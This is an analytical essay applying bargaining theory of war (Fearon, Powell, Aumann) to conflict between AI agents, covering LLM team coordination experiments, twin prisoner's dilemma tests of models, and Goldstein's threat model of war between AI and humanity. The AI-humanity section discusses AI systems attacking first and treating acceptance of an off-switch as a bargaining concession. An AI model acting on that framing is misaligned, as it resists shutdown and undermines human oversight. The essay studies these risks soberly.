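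Runs that included these cancellations usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them, even though the cancellations look like the clearest fighting in the study. A good coordinator would also cancel Omar's routine checks to make room for Nadia's launch tests, though Omar might reasonably object that nobody asked him. Opus 5's agents left everyone else's jobs alone, yet its teams achieved less than half of what its coordinator did. Agents can waste a shared budget without attacking each other if each leaves it to the others to cancel jobs.

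The agents' separate loyalties cannot explain the whole gap, because the coordinator served everyone and could also see everyone's requests. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues raised the Opus 5 team's score to 95.3%, well above its coordinator's, by telling the agents to insist on same-day appointments, act on what they heard from other callers and book before ending the call. Each agent still served its own patient. In the group bookings, an agent often placed the order before it had read the message containing the request. Blocking the checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the Opus 5 runs that had failed. The agents mostly failed because they lacked information or didn't follow through, and a team with one joint goal could fail in the same way.

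The computing budget is closer to the kings' problem, because some users' jobs had to be dropped. When Paliskara and colleagues added a leader with no jobs of its own and told it to rank the work by value, the Claude teams of four and eight agents did better than their coordinators. The leader had some advantage in this comparison, since the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone. Still, the result fits Parfit's diagnosis. The other agents kept their separate users, but the leader had an aim that favoured none of them, and in some versions only the leader could change the jobs.

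### Whether exact copies should cooperate

Copies of one model may have a reason to cooperate that Francis and Charles lacked. If two agents reason in exactly the same way, neither can expect to betray the other while the other cooperates, because whatever leads one to betray will lead the other to do the same.

In one game, two players each receive 10 points and can put some of them into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally. Each point a player contributes therefore returns 0.8 to that player and gives 0.8 to the other. If each player cares only about their own points and must contribute everything or nothing, the payoffs are as follows.

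| | The other player contributes 10 | The other player contributes 0 |
|---|---|---|
| You contribute 10 | You 16, other 16 | You 8, other 18 |
| You contribute 0 | You 18, other 8 | You 10, other 10 |

You do 2 points better by contributing nothing, whatever the other player does. But if both players reason this way, each gets 10 when they could have had 16. The parents faced the same kind of dilemma, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

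In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the other player is an exact copy of you that receives the same information. Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the action with the best effects, so you should still contribute nothing, because your choice does not cause your copy's. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Contributing would be excellent news, since it would mean that your copy had contributed too, so under this theory you should contribute and get 16.

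When the two players are certain to make the same choice, the evidential answer seems right. The causal argument compares outcomes in which they choose differently, and exact copies never reach those outcomes. The match does not need to be perfect. If the other player makes the same choice as you with probability m, then on the evidential view contributing is worth 8 + 8m and keeping your points is worth 18 − 8m, so contributing is better whenever m is above 62.5%.

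Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, used a 20-round version of this game to test whether language models behave differently when they believe they are playing against themselves. Each round, a model could contribute any whole number of points from 0 to 10. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. In some games the researchers told each model that it was playing another AI agent, and in others they told it, falsely, that it was playing itself. They also either instructed each model to be selfish, instructed it to put the common good first, or gave it only the rules.

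When both players were told to be selfish, all four models contributed more if they believed they were playing themselves, by an average of 2.0 to 3.3 points a round. One passage of the paper describes a decrease, but its table of results shows an increase for every model. When both players were told to serve the common good, contributions were 0.4 to 2.8 points lower if the models believed they were playing themselves.

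The increase among selfish players fits the twin argument, but it may instead be due to a missing instruction. The appendix to Long and Teplica's paper omits the selfish instruction from the prompt for a selfish model facing itself, although the main text includes it. If the models received the appendix version, they may have contributed more simply because nobody had told them to be selfish. Pairs that received only the rules never had that instruction, and their contributions rose by just 0.1 to 0.5 points.

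Long and Teplica then repeated the games with reworded prompts, without asking the models for their reasons or reminding them each round whom they were playing. Among selfish pairs, the effect of believing that they faced themselves nearly vanished. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 contributed 0.1 and 0.5 points more, while Llama 4 and Qwen3 contributed 0.5 and 0.6 points less.

In a third study, each model played three real copies of itself. With four players, each point in the pot returns only 0.4 to each player. If three contribute everything, they get 12 points each, more than the 10 they would keep if nobody contributed, but the one who holds back gets 22. When the models knew that the other players were copies, selfish Qwen3 contributed up to 2.5 points more and selfish Llama 4 contributed less. Selfish Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o showed no significant difference. Sonnet 4 did contribute more, by up to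 nearly 2.5 points, when told to seek mutual benefit, but an agent with that aim does not need the twin argument to have a reason to contribute.

These games show little sign that selfish models cooperated because they expected their choices to match. When the models gave reasons, they seldom discussed what it meant to be playing against themselves. All four models date from 2025 or earlier and are well behind current ones, which may be better at following the twin argument.

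A better reasoner might also notice that the argument depends on the copies facing the same choice, while copies at work usually have different instructions. Suppose two copies want the only free slot on a computer. One has a job worth 10 to its user, and the other has a job worth 2. If they fight over the slot and each wins half the time, the first expects 5 and the second expects 1. If the more valuable job always goes first, they get 10 and 0, so the second copy does better by fighting.

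Before the copies know which job they will have, both should favour the rule, which is worth 5 to each on average, compared with 3 for fighting. Once they have read their instructions, the agent with the minor job loses by following the rule. It might still step aside if it acted on the policy it would have chosen beforehand, and some decision theorists think it should. But that takes a further commitment, which agents don't have just because they are copies. The agent with the important job would not have to return the favour.

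Suppose Francis and Charles were exact copies in identical rooms, each wanting Milan for himself. They could both claim it or both give it up, but they could not agree that Francis should have it, because any thought that led one to step aside would lead the other to do the same. They would need something outside themselves to tell them apart, such as a coin toss, and both should prefer a toss to a war. But after the toss, one would know that he had won and the other that he had lost. They would no longer face the same choice, so the loser could break the agreement without expecting the winner to do the same.

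## A declining power and a rising one that agree on every fact

Like Francis and Charles with their coin toss, any two rivals who do not enjoy fighting should have some alternative to war that both prefer. The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, treated this as the central puzzle about war. War destroys lives and wealth, so however it ends, both sides would have done better to agree on the same outcome beforehand. In his view, an explanation of a war has to identify what kept two rational governments from a deal that both preferred. Showing that both thought the war worth fighting does not do this. Neither does pointing out that no world government stops states from attacking each other, since that only leaves them free to fight without giving them a reason to.

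### Deals that both sides prefer to war

Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 1 in total, which they can divide. A's share is x and B's is 1 − x. If they fight, A wins the whole territory with probability p, and the war costs them c_A and c_B. Fighting is then worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. A prefers a deal to war if x is above p − c_A, and B prefers it if x is below p + c_B, so both prefer any division in the range

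p − c_A < x < p + c_B

The width of this bargaining range is c_A + c_B, the total cost of the war, so some deal is better than war for both sides whenever fighting costs anything. In Fearon's illustration, two people can keep $100 if they agree how to split it, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each at least $31.

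The result holds even if each side wants the whole prize and cares nothing for the other. It requires that the prize be divisible, that neither side be fond of gambling for high stakes, and that both recognise a single true chance of victory. The deal need not be fair. If A had a 99% chance of winning and war would cost each side only 0.01, the range would leave B with at most 2% of the territory.

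### War without disagreement

Two sides that agree on every fact can still fight when the balance of power is about to change. Suppose A and B now dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. They can fight in either period, the winner keeps the prize from then on, and a war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Both know that A will be strong in the first period and weak in the second.

| | A's chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.2 | A's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.3 |
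|---|---|---|
| What A gets by fighting now | 2 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5 | 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3 |
| What B could get by fighting later | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 |
| The most B will concede later | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |
| The most peace can give A | 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 | 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 |
| Result | War | Peace can hold |

When A's chance of winning will fall from 0.8 in the first period to 0.2 in the second, A fights at once, even though both sides would prefer some deals to war. If A took 0.8 of the prize in each period, A would get 1.6 and B would get 0.4, while war gives them 1.5 and 0.3. But in the second period, the deal would leave B with 0.2 when it could get 0.7 by fighting. A fights in the first period because it expects B to demand new terms in the second.

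B would gladly hand over the entire prize in the first period, because it would still end up with 0.7 instead of 0.3, but it has no way to bind itself to be generous later. Ana and Ben had the same commitment problem with their small umbrella. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, and need not expect an attack.

B could prevent the war by holding back its own growth. If A kept at least a 40% chance of winning in the second period, B would be willing to concede up to 0.5 then, and peace could match the 1.5 that A gets by fighting. In Fearon's interpretation, European states that gained territory in the past sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains so that the rivals would have less reason to attack.

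*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a general condition for such wars. Peace fails when the rise in what one side can secure by fighting exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides together would save by not fighting, here 0.2. In the left-hand column, B can secure 0.3 by fighting now and 0.7 by fighting later, a rise of 0.4, so there is war. In the right-hand column, the rise is from 0.5 to 0.6, which is less than the surplus.

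Even then, peace is not certain. A will wait only if it expects at least 0.3 in the second period, but once that period arrives, it would accept as little as 0.2 rather than fight. If B could hold A to 0.2, peace would be worth only 1.2 to A, and A would fight at the start. A state with more bargaining power keeps more of the surplus, which, as Powell notes, helps protect it against a decline.

He also considers states that share a prize indefinitely and care a great deal about the future. If war would destroy a tenth of everything they will ever divide, a sudden shift of more than about 11 percentage points in the chance of winning is enough to cause a war.

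Two other commitment problems work in much the same way. In the first, attacking first improves a state's odds, so a state that waits gives its rival that advantage. No division of the prize is safe once A's chance of winning if it strikes first exceeds its chance if it strikes second by more than the total cost of the war. In the second, the prize is itself a source of power. In 1939 Stalin wanted some small Finnish islands, apparently to defend Leningrad, and Finland refused partly because it expected him to use them to press for more. Fearon suggests this may have contributed to a war both countries wished to avoid. In his later work, which Powell extends, a series of small concessions need not lead to war if each changes the odds only slightly. The danger arises when a concession, such as a mountain pass, changes them abruptly.

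Powell also describes a problem that can arise without any shift in power. Two states that deter each other must pay for their armies every year, and one of them may prefer a single war that would let it disarm if it won. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union would drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship.

### Germany and Russia in 1914

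German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian military power, and Fearon thinks this made them readier to risk a war. Even if Russia never attacked Germany or its ally, Austria-Hungary, a stronger Russia could have pursued a bolder policy in the Balkans, which Austrian and German leaders thought would threaten Austria-Hungary's stability at home. While it was still relatively weak, Russia might have been glad to promise restraint in return for peace. But nobody could have enforced that promise once Russia was stronger, so there was little point in proposing it.

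Historians disagree about how much this fear explains. A. J. P. Taylor held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, one started to keep a rival from growing stronger. Others think the leaders involved did not want the First World War, while a school associated with Fritz Fischer argues that it was wanted. The political scientist Jack Levy doubts that preventive motives alone are often enough to cause a war. At the start of the crisis, German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would let Austria do as it wished with Serbia, which fits poorly with an aim of fighting Russia before it grew stronger.

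Fearon takes a middle position: fear of decline made Germany more willing to gamble but did not produce the war. That seems reasonable, but it means 1914 is not a clean example of war between states that agreed on the facts. Germany also misjudged what Russia and Britain would do.

### Bluffing

Fearon asks why German leaders did not simply ask the Russians and the British what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia. The Russian foreign minister did warn the German ambassador on 21 July that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. But three days earlier the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and Russia would have issued the same warning even if it meant to back down. The German chancellor hid how strongly Germany had backed Austria because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. As a result, the British foreign secretary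 may not have seen the need for a firmer warning until 29 July.

Secrets of this kind can cause a war even if both sides agree on each side's chance of winning. Suppose A and B each have an even chance, and war would harm A by 0.1 and B by either 0.1 or 0.4. B knows which, but A thinks the two are equally likely. A can demand a share of the territory, and B can accept or fight.

B would accept a demand for 0.6 whether its cost of war were high or low, but it would accept a demand for 0.9 only if its cost were high. Demanding 0.6 gives A 0.6 for certain, while demanding 0.9 gives it an even chance of getting 0.9 or a war worth 0.4, for an average of 0.65. A therefore demands 0.9 and runs an even risk of war. B could announce that its cost is low, but it would say so whether or not it was true, so A would learn nothing. To convince A, B would have to do something a bluffer would not dare to,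 such as mobilising its army, and that can itself start the war.

In the terms of Tyler's formula, A and B do not share their perceptions. Private information can also lead both sides to expect victory, which shrinks or eliminates the bargaining range. In 1904, Japan knew much more than Russia about the quality of the Japanese army, but explaining how it planned to win would have made victory less likely.

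Gartzke replied in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining a particular war is like explaining why a tossed coin landed heads. The example above supports this, since whether war breaks out depends on which kind of B is on the other side. Fearon had already granted that secrecy and the lack of an enforcer, as permanent features of international politics, cannot by themselves explain why one dispute ends in war and another does not.

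Powell thinks scholars have relied too heavily on private information to explain war. If it were the only cause, war should become less likely as the sides learned more about each other. But in 1939 Britain became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. Long civil wars are also hard to explain this way. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, by which time both sides usually have a good idea of each other's strength. A commitment problem can keep such a war going even when the sides have little left to learn about each other.

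### Prizes that cannot be divided

If a prize can go to only one side, every possible settlement might be worse than war for somebody. Fearon accepts that this is logically possible but doubts that it explains many wars. States can compensate each other with money, as when the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, or with concessions elsewhere. They can take turns, or they can draw lots, as Mafia bosses have apparently done to share out construction contracts. He grants that some of these solutions would be unworkable in practice. For example, in the dispute over the Spanish throne that set off the Franco-Prussian War, probably no one proposed that the two candidates alternate as king.

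Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. A war over a throne is already a lottery, but a destructive one. If A would win with probability p, both sides would do better to draw lots with the same odds and avoid the damage of fighting. They don't because the loser may not accept the result, which is also the weakness of the kings' coin toss. Suppose Milan is indivisible and worth 1 to each king, their armies are equal, and a war would do each of them 0.1 of damage. Before the toss, each king expects 0.5 from it and only 0.4 from a war. But the king who loses the toss gets nothing if he accepts the result, and he can still expect 0.4 from a war.

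### A list of causes for artificial agents

Fearon wrote about states, but his argument applies to any agents that weigh the losses from fighting against their chances of winning. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton extends it to artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with broadly human abilities or better. The page is part of a 2022 series by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni on reducing conflict between such systems. Clifton lists six ways that agents who maximise expected utility could reach an outcome even though they would all prefer a different one.

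| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| An agent has private information that it cannot or will not disclose | B conceals what a war would cost it |
| Agents cannot make binding commitments | A rising state cannot promise to stay generous |
| The prize is indivisible and the agents cannot draw lots | Two claimants want one throne |
| Agents settle on a bad equilibrium although a better one exists | Two hunters chase hares separately when they could catch a stag together |
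| Agents try to coordinate but choose actions that clash | Two drivers head for each other, each expecting the other to swerve |
| An agent refuses to cooperate because it fears punishment for cooperating | Possible in theory, but Clifton considers it implausible |

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which each agent's choice is its best response to the others'. Clifton uses this idea to argue that the list is complete apart from a few implausible cases. Kalai and colleagues proved in 2010 that agents can reach, in equilibrium, any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone, provided they have no secrets, can make commitments that depend on each other's commitments, and can let a shared random draw decide between them. Now suppose that agents have predicted each other's strategies correctly and are in equilibrium, but still fight. If every equilibrium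 available to them involves conflict, they must lack at least one of those three conditions. If a peaceful equilibrium exists, they have settled on a worse one.

The remaining case is agents that predicted each other wrongly. Either they all sought a good outcome but chose strategies that clashed, or at least one chose a strategy that could never have led to a good outcome.

The argument is informal, as Clifton says, and it seems to leave out the possibility that two agents have the same information but start from different priors. Each could then expect to win although neither was hiding anything. Fearon rules this out by assuming a common prior, following the economist John Harsanyi. Clifton requires only that agents maximise expected utility given their own beliefs, which agents with different priors can do. His list is close to complete for agents with a common prior, but it needs another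 entry to cover agents without one.

It also leaves out agents for whom conflict is not costly, which Clifton discusses separately. A purely spiteful agent wants whatever its rival does not want, so no outcome is better for both. He thinks such extremes are unlikely, but milder spite or a taste for risk would still narrow the range of deals that agents prefer to fighting. Training could encourage spite if it rewarded AI systems for beating their opponents rather than for doing well.

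Very capable AIs might escape some of these problems by letting rivals inspect copies of them, or by building a joint successor bound to carry out a treaty. Clifton gives several reasons why they might not always do so. Becoming transparent may take time that an AI in a close race does not have. AIs may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can make credible promises. Some minds may also be too complicated for anyone to verify. And a better ability to commit does not always help peace, since it makes threats as well as promises more credible, and agents can commit to incompatible demands.

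### AI and humanity

In the philosopher Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), humanity is the declining power. Goldstein considers AI systems that are roughly as powerful as humans, can reason strategically and have goals that conflict with ours. Their abilities grow, sometimes suddenly, as developers add data and computing power, and the systems may speed up this growth by improving themselves. Humans could not trust such systems to keep an agreement after becoming stronger, so humans might attack while they still had the advantage. The AI systems could foresee this and attack first.

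Some of the most obvious things humans and AI systems could bargain over would shift the balance of power between them. Letting the systems improve themselves would make them stronger, and accepting an off-switch would make them weaker. Both concessions are hard to trade, as the Finnish islands were, because they affect the next round of bargaining.

Goldstein also expects the two sides to disagree about who would win, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and no such war has happened. He thinks a war would be hard to limit once it began. Human enemies can often stop at an obvious line, such as a coast or a rule against killing civilians, because each side has something similar to lose. AI systems may have no civilians or cities for humans to spare in return. Goldstein classes this as a commitment problem, but it is closer to what Clifton calls miscoordination, because in the game Goldstein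 uses as an illustration, neither side would gain by escalating if it expected the other to hold back.

Of Goldstein's remedies, a cap on the growth of AI capabilities most directly addresses the commitment problem. It does for humanity what B's restraint does for A in the two-period example. He also suggests giving AI systems property rights, so that they gain from trade, and perhaps their own territory. These measures could make peace more valuable to both sides, but they could also make AI systems more powerful, which a cap is meant to prevent.

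Commenters on the online introduction to *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* questioned whether the model applies. One doubted that there would be a single human side and a single AI side. Goldstein answered that he needs only one AI, or several acting together, with enough power to compete with states. War is possible under that condition, but peace looks harder, because a treaty with one group of AIs would not bind the rest.

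Another commenter rejected the idea that human-level power covers a wide range of abilities. If AI systems pass through that range quickly, the time for bargaining will be short. Goldstein agrees that his model does not cover AI systems dramatically stronger than humans, just as it does not cover people stepping on anthills. If the stronger side would lose almost nothing in a war, the weaker side has very little to bargain with. A third comment likened an AI catastrophe to a hurricane or an asteroid, which nobody can negotiate with. Goldstein's argument assumes an opponent that plans around what others will do, so it would not cover an AI like that.

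### The same prize with identical motives

Suppose that the declining state and the rising state have identical motives and share all their beliefs, including the belief that they want the same thing. Each values the prize at 1 per period, whoever holds it, and counts the cost of a war to either side as a loss. Peace is worth 2 to each state, and a war at the start is worth 1.8, whoever wins. Neither value would change if A's chance of winning fell from 0.8 to 0.2, or even from 1 to 0.

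A has no reason to attack while it is strong, and it needs no promise from B. B has no reason to bluff, and if the prize is a throne that can't be shared, both sides would accept either candidate.

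## Two duellists, and two partners who judge a risk differently

The declining and rising states had no reason for war when their motives were identical, but they also shared all their beliefs. Agents who have seen the same evidence can still disagree if they start from different priors, the possibility that Clifton's list of causes leaves out. Such agents may fight when each wants the other to lose, but also when they want exactly the same thing.

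In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) describe two gentlemen who agree to a duel at dawn that will kill one of them. Either can back down. Each man scores winning at 1, calling the duel off at 0 and dying at −5, so their motives are symmetric. If a man thinks he will win with probability p, the duel is worth p − 5(1 − p) to him, which is above 0 when p is above five sixths, or about 83%. Each man is at least 85% sure of winning, so the duel is worth at least 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1 to him, and both turn up.

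The duellists' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to at least 170%, when they should add up to 100%. If they shared one estimate, whatever it was, their expected payoffs would add up to −4, because the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 5. At least one of them would then expect a net loss and would not fight.

Both men expect to gain from the duel, but unlike two people who enjoy brawling, neither wants to duel for its own sake, and a milder contest could suit both better. If they used blunted swords, and the winner still gained 1 while the loser lost only 1, each would expect 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7.

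Economists usually hold that if everybody prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. Gilboa and colleagues use the duel to show why this is doubtful when people's beliefs contradict each other. The men want opposite outcomes and agree to fight only because each expects to win. The economist Philippe Mongin calls this "spurious unanimity". Gilboa and colleagues would apply the principle only to options whose probabilities everyone accepts. They prove that society's probabilities must then be a weighted average of its members' probabilities, and its utilities a weighted sum of theirs. If the two duellists count equally and each is 85% sure of winning, the averaged probabilities give each man an even chance, and the duel's combined expected utility is −4. The men's agreement is no argument for the duel, though this does not show that anyone should stop it.

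*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects even to the restricted principle, because people may all prefer an option they would all reject if they pooled their private information.

### Why a common prior rules out open disagreement

Each duellist may have private evidence of his own skill, which could explain why their estimates differ at first, but not why they still disagree after comparing them. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal.

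One of his examples involves a coin that may be biased. Ana and Ben start by thinking every possible bias is equally likely, and each secretly tosses the coin once. Ana gets heads, which raises her probability of heads on the next toss from 1/2 to 2/3. Ben gets tails, which lowers his to 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out that the other saw the opposite result, and both return to 1/2.

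Ana and Ben need longer to agree if each may have tossed the coin several times. Three heads in four tosses would also give Ana 2/3, so Ben cannot tell how much evidence she has. Each may give more weight to their own tosses at first. But Aumann's theorem implies that if they keep announcing their revised probabilities, those probabilities will eventually match.

Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. In another example adapted from Aumann, someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and Ana and Ben each estimate the probability that it is an outer card (the 1 or the 4). Ana learns whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Ben learns only whether it is the 4. The card is the 1, so Ana's probability is 1/2 and Ben's is 1/3.

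Each can work out the other's probability. Ana's would be 1/2 whether the card was low or high, and Ben's is 1/3 for every card except the 4. But Ben does not know that Ana knows his probability, because if the card were the 3, she could not rule out that he had seen the 4. They can therefore still disagree even though each knows the other's probability.

Ana and Ben can resolve their disagreement by announcing their numbers in turn. When Ben announces 1/3, Ana learns that the card is not the 4. If it were the 3, she would now be certain that it was not an outer card. So when she repeats 1/2, Ben can rule out the 3 and moves to 1/2 too.

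The proof is short. When both probabilities are common knowledge, it is also common knowledge that the truth lies within a certain set of possibilities. Ana would assign the event the same probability wherever in that set the truth lay, so her probability must equal the probability of the event given the whole set. The same is true of Ben's. Because they share a prior, they agree on the probability given the whole set, so their own probabilities must be equal.

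Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, points out that the proof needs more than the theorem's usual statement suggests. It must be common knowledge which prior the two people share, that both update on their evidence by the standard rule, that they update only on truths, and that whoever knows something also knows that they know it. Lederman constructs examples in which all these conditions hold but one is not common knowledge, and the people openly disagree. A lasting disagreement between two reasonable people therefore does not prove that they had different priors.

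### Whether agents should start from the same prior

Harsanyi argued that people who had always received exactly the same information would have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities, and Fearon followed him in assuming a common prior. Aumann noticed that his theorem might count against Harsanyi's view, because people who respect each other's opinions often disagree strongly. He thought this evidence inconclusive, since each person may suspect the other of biased reasoning.

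Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists let each person have their own utilities but not their own probabilities, when the standard theory derives both separately for each decision maker. He also thought that an assumption that rules out public disagreement would fail to explain much of what people do. Lederman's examples weaken the second argument, because a common prior rules out public disagreement only with the further assumptions about common knowledge.

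*Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson, 2006) defends common priors by considering where priors come from. If you learned that you believed fleas could sing only because experimenters had altered your brain, you would probably drop the belief. Similarly, suppose Ana inherited a gene for optimism and her sister did not. The rules of inheritance treat siblings alike, and who gets the gene does not depend on how good the future will be. If Ana accepts this, Hanson argues, she cannot consistently remain more optimistic than her sister. To do so, she would have to think that her own prior would have been more pessimistic if the future were worse, and that her sister's prior did not depend on the truth in this way.

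His argument requires each person's prior to match what they would have believed if, from some earlier standpoint, they had learned which priors everyone would get. People who accept this requirement and agree closely enough about where their priors came from must have the same prior. But they might disagree about that too, and the argument doesn't settle disagreements about origins.

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) does not assume a common prior, because AI systems cannot be expected to share one with every person they work with on every task, and even two people are unlikely to share one. Scott Aaronson showed that two agents with a common prior can reach approximate agreement in a number of messages that does not depend on the number of possible states of the world. Without a common prior, the number of messages in Nayebi's guarantee grows in proportion to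 the number of states, and a task that can vary in 30 yes-or-no ways has more than a billion states. Messages in this model work by ruling out possible states, so more talk would not help two people who had already told each other everything they knew.

### Whether confidence on both sides can cause a war

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two countries disagree about their relative power. Fearon's bargaining range shows why this is plausible. Suppose two countries dispute a territory, and each would suffer losses from a war equal to 10% of the territory's value. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, both will insist on at least 60% of the territory, and no division can satisfy them.

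Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argue that this cannot happen between rational opponents with a common prior. They illustrate the argument with a dice game. Ana and Ben each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the player with the higher number wins 1 and the other loses 1, while a tie gives both 0. Each also pays a small fee to play. If either declines, both get 0.

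If Ben would play with any roll, Ana should play whenever she rolls a 4 or more. But Ben can reason the same way, so he will play only with a 4 or more, and the best Ana can do with a 4 is tie. Both should therefore hold out for a 5 or a 6, but then a 5 can at best tie too. Two players with 6s would tie and pay the fee for nothing, so neither ever agrees to play.

Fey and Ramsay extend this result to disputes in which war happens only if both sides choose it over a settlement, and both know when it is about to begin. Averaged over all the situations in which war would break out, the two sides' chances of winning add up to 1, and so do their shares under the settlement. War also causes losses, so it cannot be better than the settlement for both sides. The result holds even if leaders sometimes ignore bad news.

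Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), object that this model lets one side impose peace on the other. Suppose both sides have an even chance of winning and a war would cost each 1/4, so fighting is worth 1/4 to each. A settlement gives the first side 4/5 and the second 1/5. The second side would rather fight, but if the first chooses the settlement, the second must accept it. Neither side is uncertain about anything, so the peace has nothing to do with their beliefs.

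In the model that Slantchev and Tarar prefer, one side makes an offer without knowing whether its opponent is strong or weak. If it is confident enough that the opponent is weak, it makes a low offer that a strong opponent would answer with war. State A took the same kind of gamble when it demanded 0.9 of the territory. They conclude that war occurs in this model exactly when both sides are optimistic.

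Their definition of optimism is broad. Suppose a strong opponent would win 70% of the time and a weak one 30%, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. By their formula, the first side makes the low offer if it puts the chance that its opponent is strong below two thirds. If it puts that chance at 60%, it counts as optimistic even though it expects to win a war only 46% of the time. In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) similarly object that the first side is optimistic about its offer rather than about the war. They add that optimism cannot be mutual when only one side has private information.

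*Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (Fey and Ramsay 2019) considers wars that either side can start when both have private information. Mutual optimism is never necessary for such a war, and even two pessimists may fight. For example, suppose each country has a hidden weakness with probability one third. A sound country beats a weak one 65% of the time, all other wars are even, a war costs each side 0.1, and peace is worth 0.5 to each. A sound country wins 55% of its wars on average, so fighting is worth only 0.45 to it. But if it expects every sound rival to attack, its own decision matters only when the rival is weak, and against a weak rival fighting is worth 0.55. It therefore attacks, and so does a sound rival. The same countries could remain at peace if each expected the other to.

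Slantchev and Tarar are right that a state can usually attack a neighbour that would rather talk, which limits how far the 2007 theorem applies to war. But the theorem does apply to a duel, which can't go ahead unless both men turn up. If they had a common prior, each would treat the other's arrival as bad news about his own chances, and at least one would go home. Fey and Ramsay accept that different priors may make war possible again. A duellist who thinks his rival was overconfident from the start learns little from seeing him arrive.

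### Two partners and one launch

*Do agents with (mutually known) identical utility functions but irreconcilable knowledge sometimes fight?*, a question posted on LessWrong, describes an imagined community whose members do not want each other to lose. They have merged their utility functions and then specialised until they can no longer follow one another's expertise. A decision theorist might claim to know something about the future of AI that machine learning researchers do not believe. Both sides could be acting in good faith, know that talking will never settle the matter, and be tempted to impose their own way. If Ana cannot explain her evidence to Ben, their disagreement can last as long as one caused by different priors.

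Suppose Ana and Ben are partners in a rocket company. Both score a safe launch at +100, an unsafe one at −100 and no launch at 0. They have read the same test reports, but because their priors differ, Ana thinks there is an 80% chance the rocket is safe and Ben thinks there is a 30% chance. If they fought over the controls, each would have a 50% chance of winning, and both would subtract 10 from the score for the damage, whichever of them suffered it.

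| | By Ana's estimate | By Ben's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | +60 | −40 |
| No launch | 0 | 0 |
| Fight over the controls | +20 | −30 |
| Coin toss | +30 | −20 |

Ana would rather fight than give way, because giving way means no launch, which she scores at 0. Ben would also rather fight, because if he gives way the launch goes ahead, which he scores at −40. They want exactly the same thing, and each is trying to keep the other from making a mistake.

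Both partners would do better to toss a coin than to fight, whoever is right about the rocket, because the toss gives the same chance of a launch and saves the 10. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose that a unanimous preference should carry weight only if a single set of beliefs could justify it for everyone. The partners' preference for the toss over the fight passes this test, but the duellists' preference for the duel over staying at home fails it, because no single estimate gives both men more than a five-sixths chance of winning.

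But the loser of the toss has reason to break the agreement. If Ana loses, she can accept 0 or start a fight worth +20. If Ben loses, he can accept −40 or start a fight worth −30. Unless something binds them, the toss is safe only if a fight would cost more than 30. Identical motives removed the commitment problem between the two states only because the states also agreed about the facts.

### Beliefs that act like motives

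Someone who saw only Ben's choices might conclude that he wanted something different from what Ana wanted. Expected utility is the sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by its score, so only these products affect what an agent does. For Ben, the products for a launch are 0.3 × 100 = 30 and 0.7 × (−100) = −70.

Imagine a third partner, Cal, who agrees with Ana that the rocket is 80% likely to be safe. Cal cares 0.375 times as much as she does about what happens if it is safe, and 3.5 times as much about what happens if it is not. Cal's products are 0.8 × 37.5 = 30 and 0.2 × (−350) = −70, the same as Ben's. Cal would therefore make all the same choices as Ben. In general, for any state of the world s,

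P_Ben(s) × u(a, s) = P_Ana(s) × [P_Ben(s) / P_Ana(s)] × u(a, s)

The term in square brackets is how much more or less Cal cares about what happens in that state. This way of treating a belief is sometimes called "probability as caring". It works unless Ana gives zero probability to something Ben thinks possible.

Morris asks why economists treat utilities as personal and probabilities as shared. The equation bears on this question because, if choices reveal only the products of probability and utility, we cannot use them to separate the two. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler answer that beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong, and that people with incompatible beliefs cannot all be right. If the company launches many rockets of the same design, Ana and Ben will find out whose estimate was closer.

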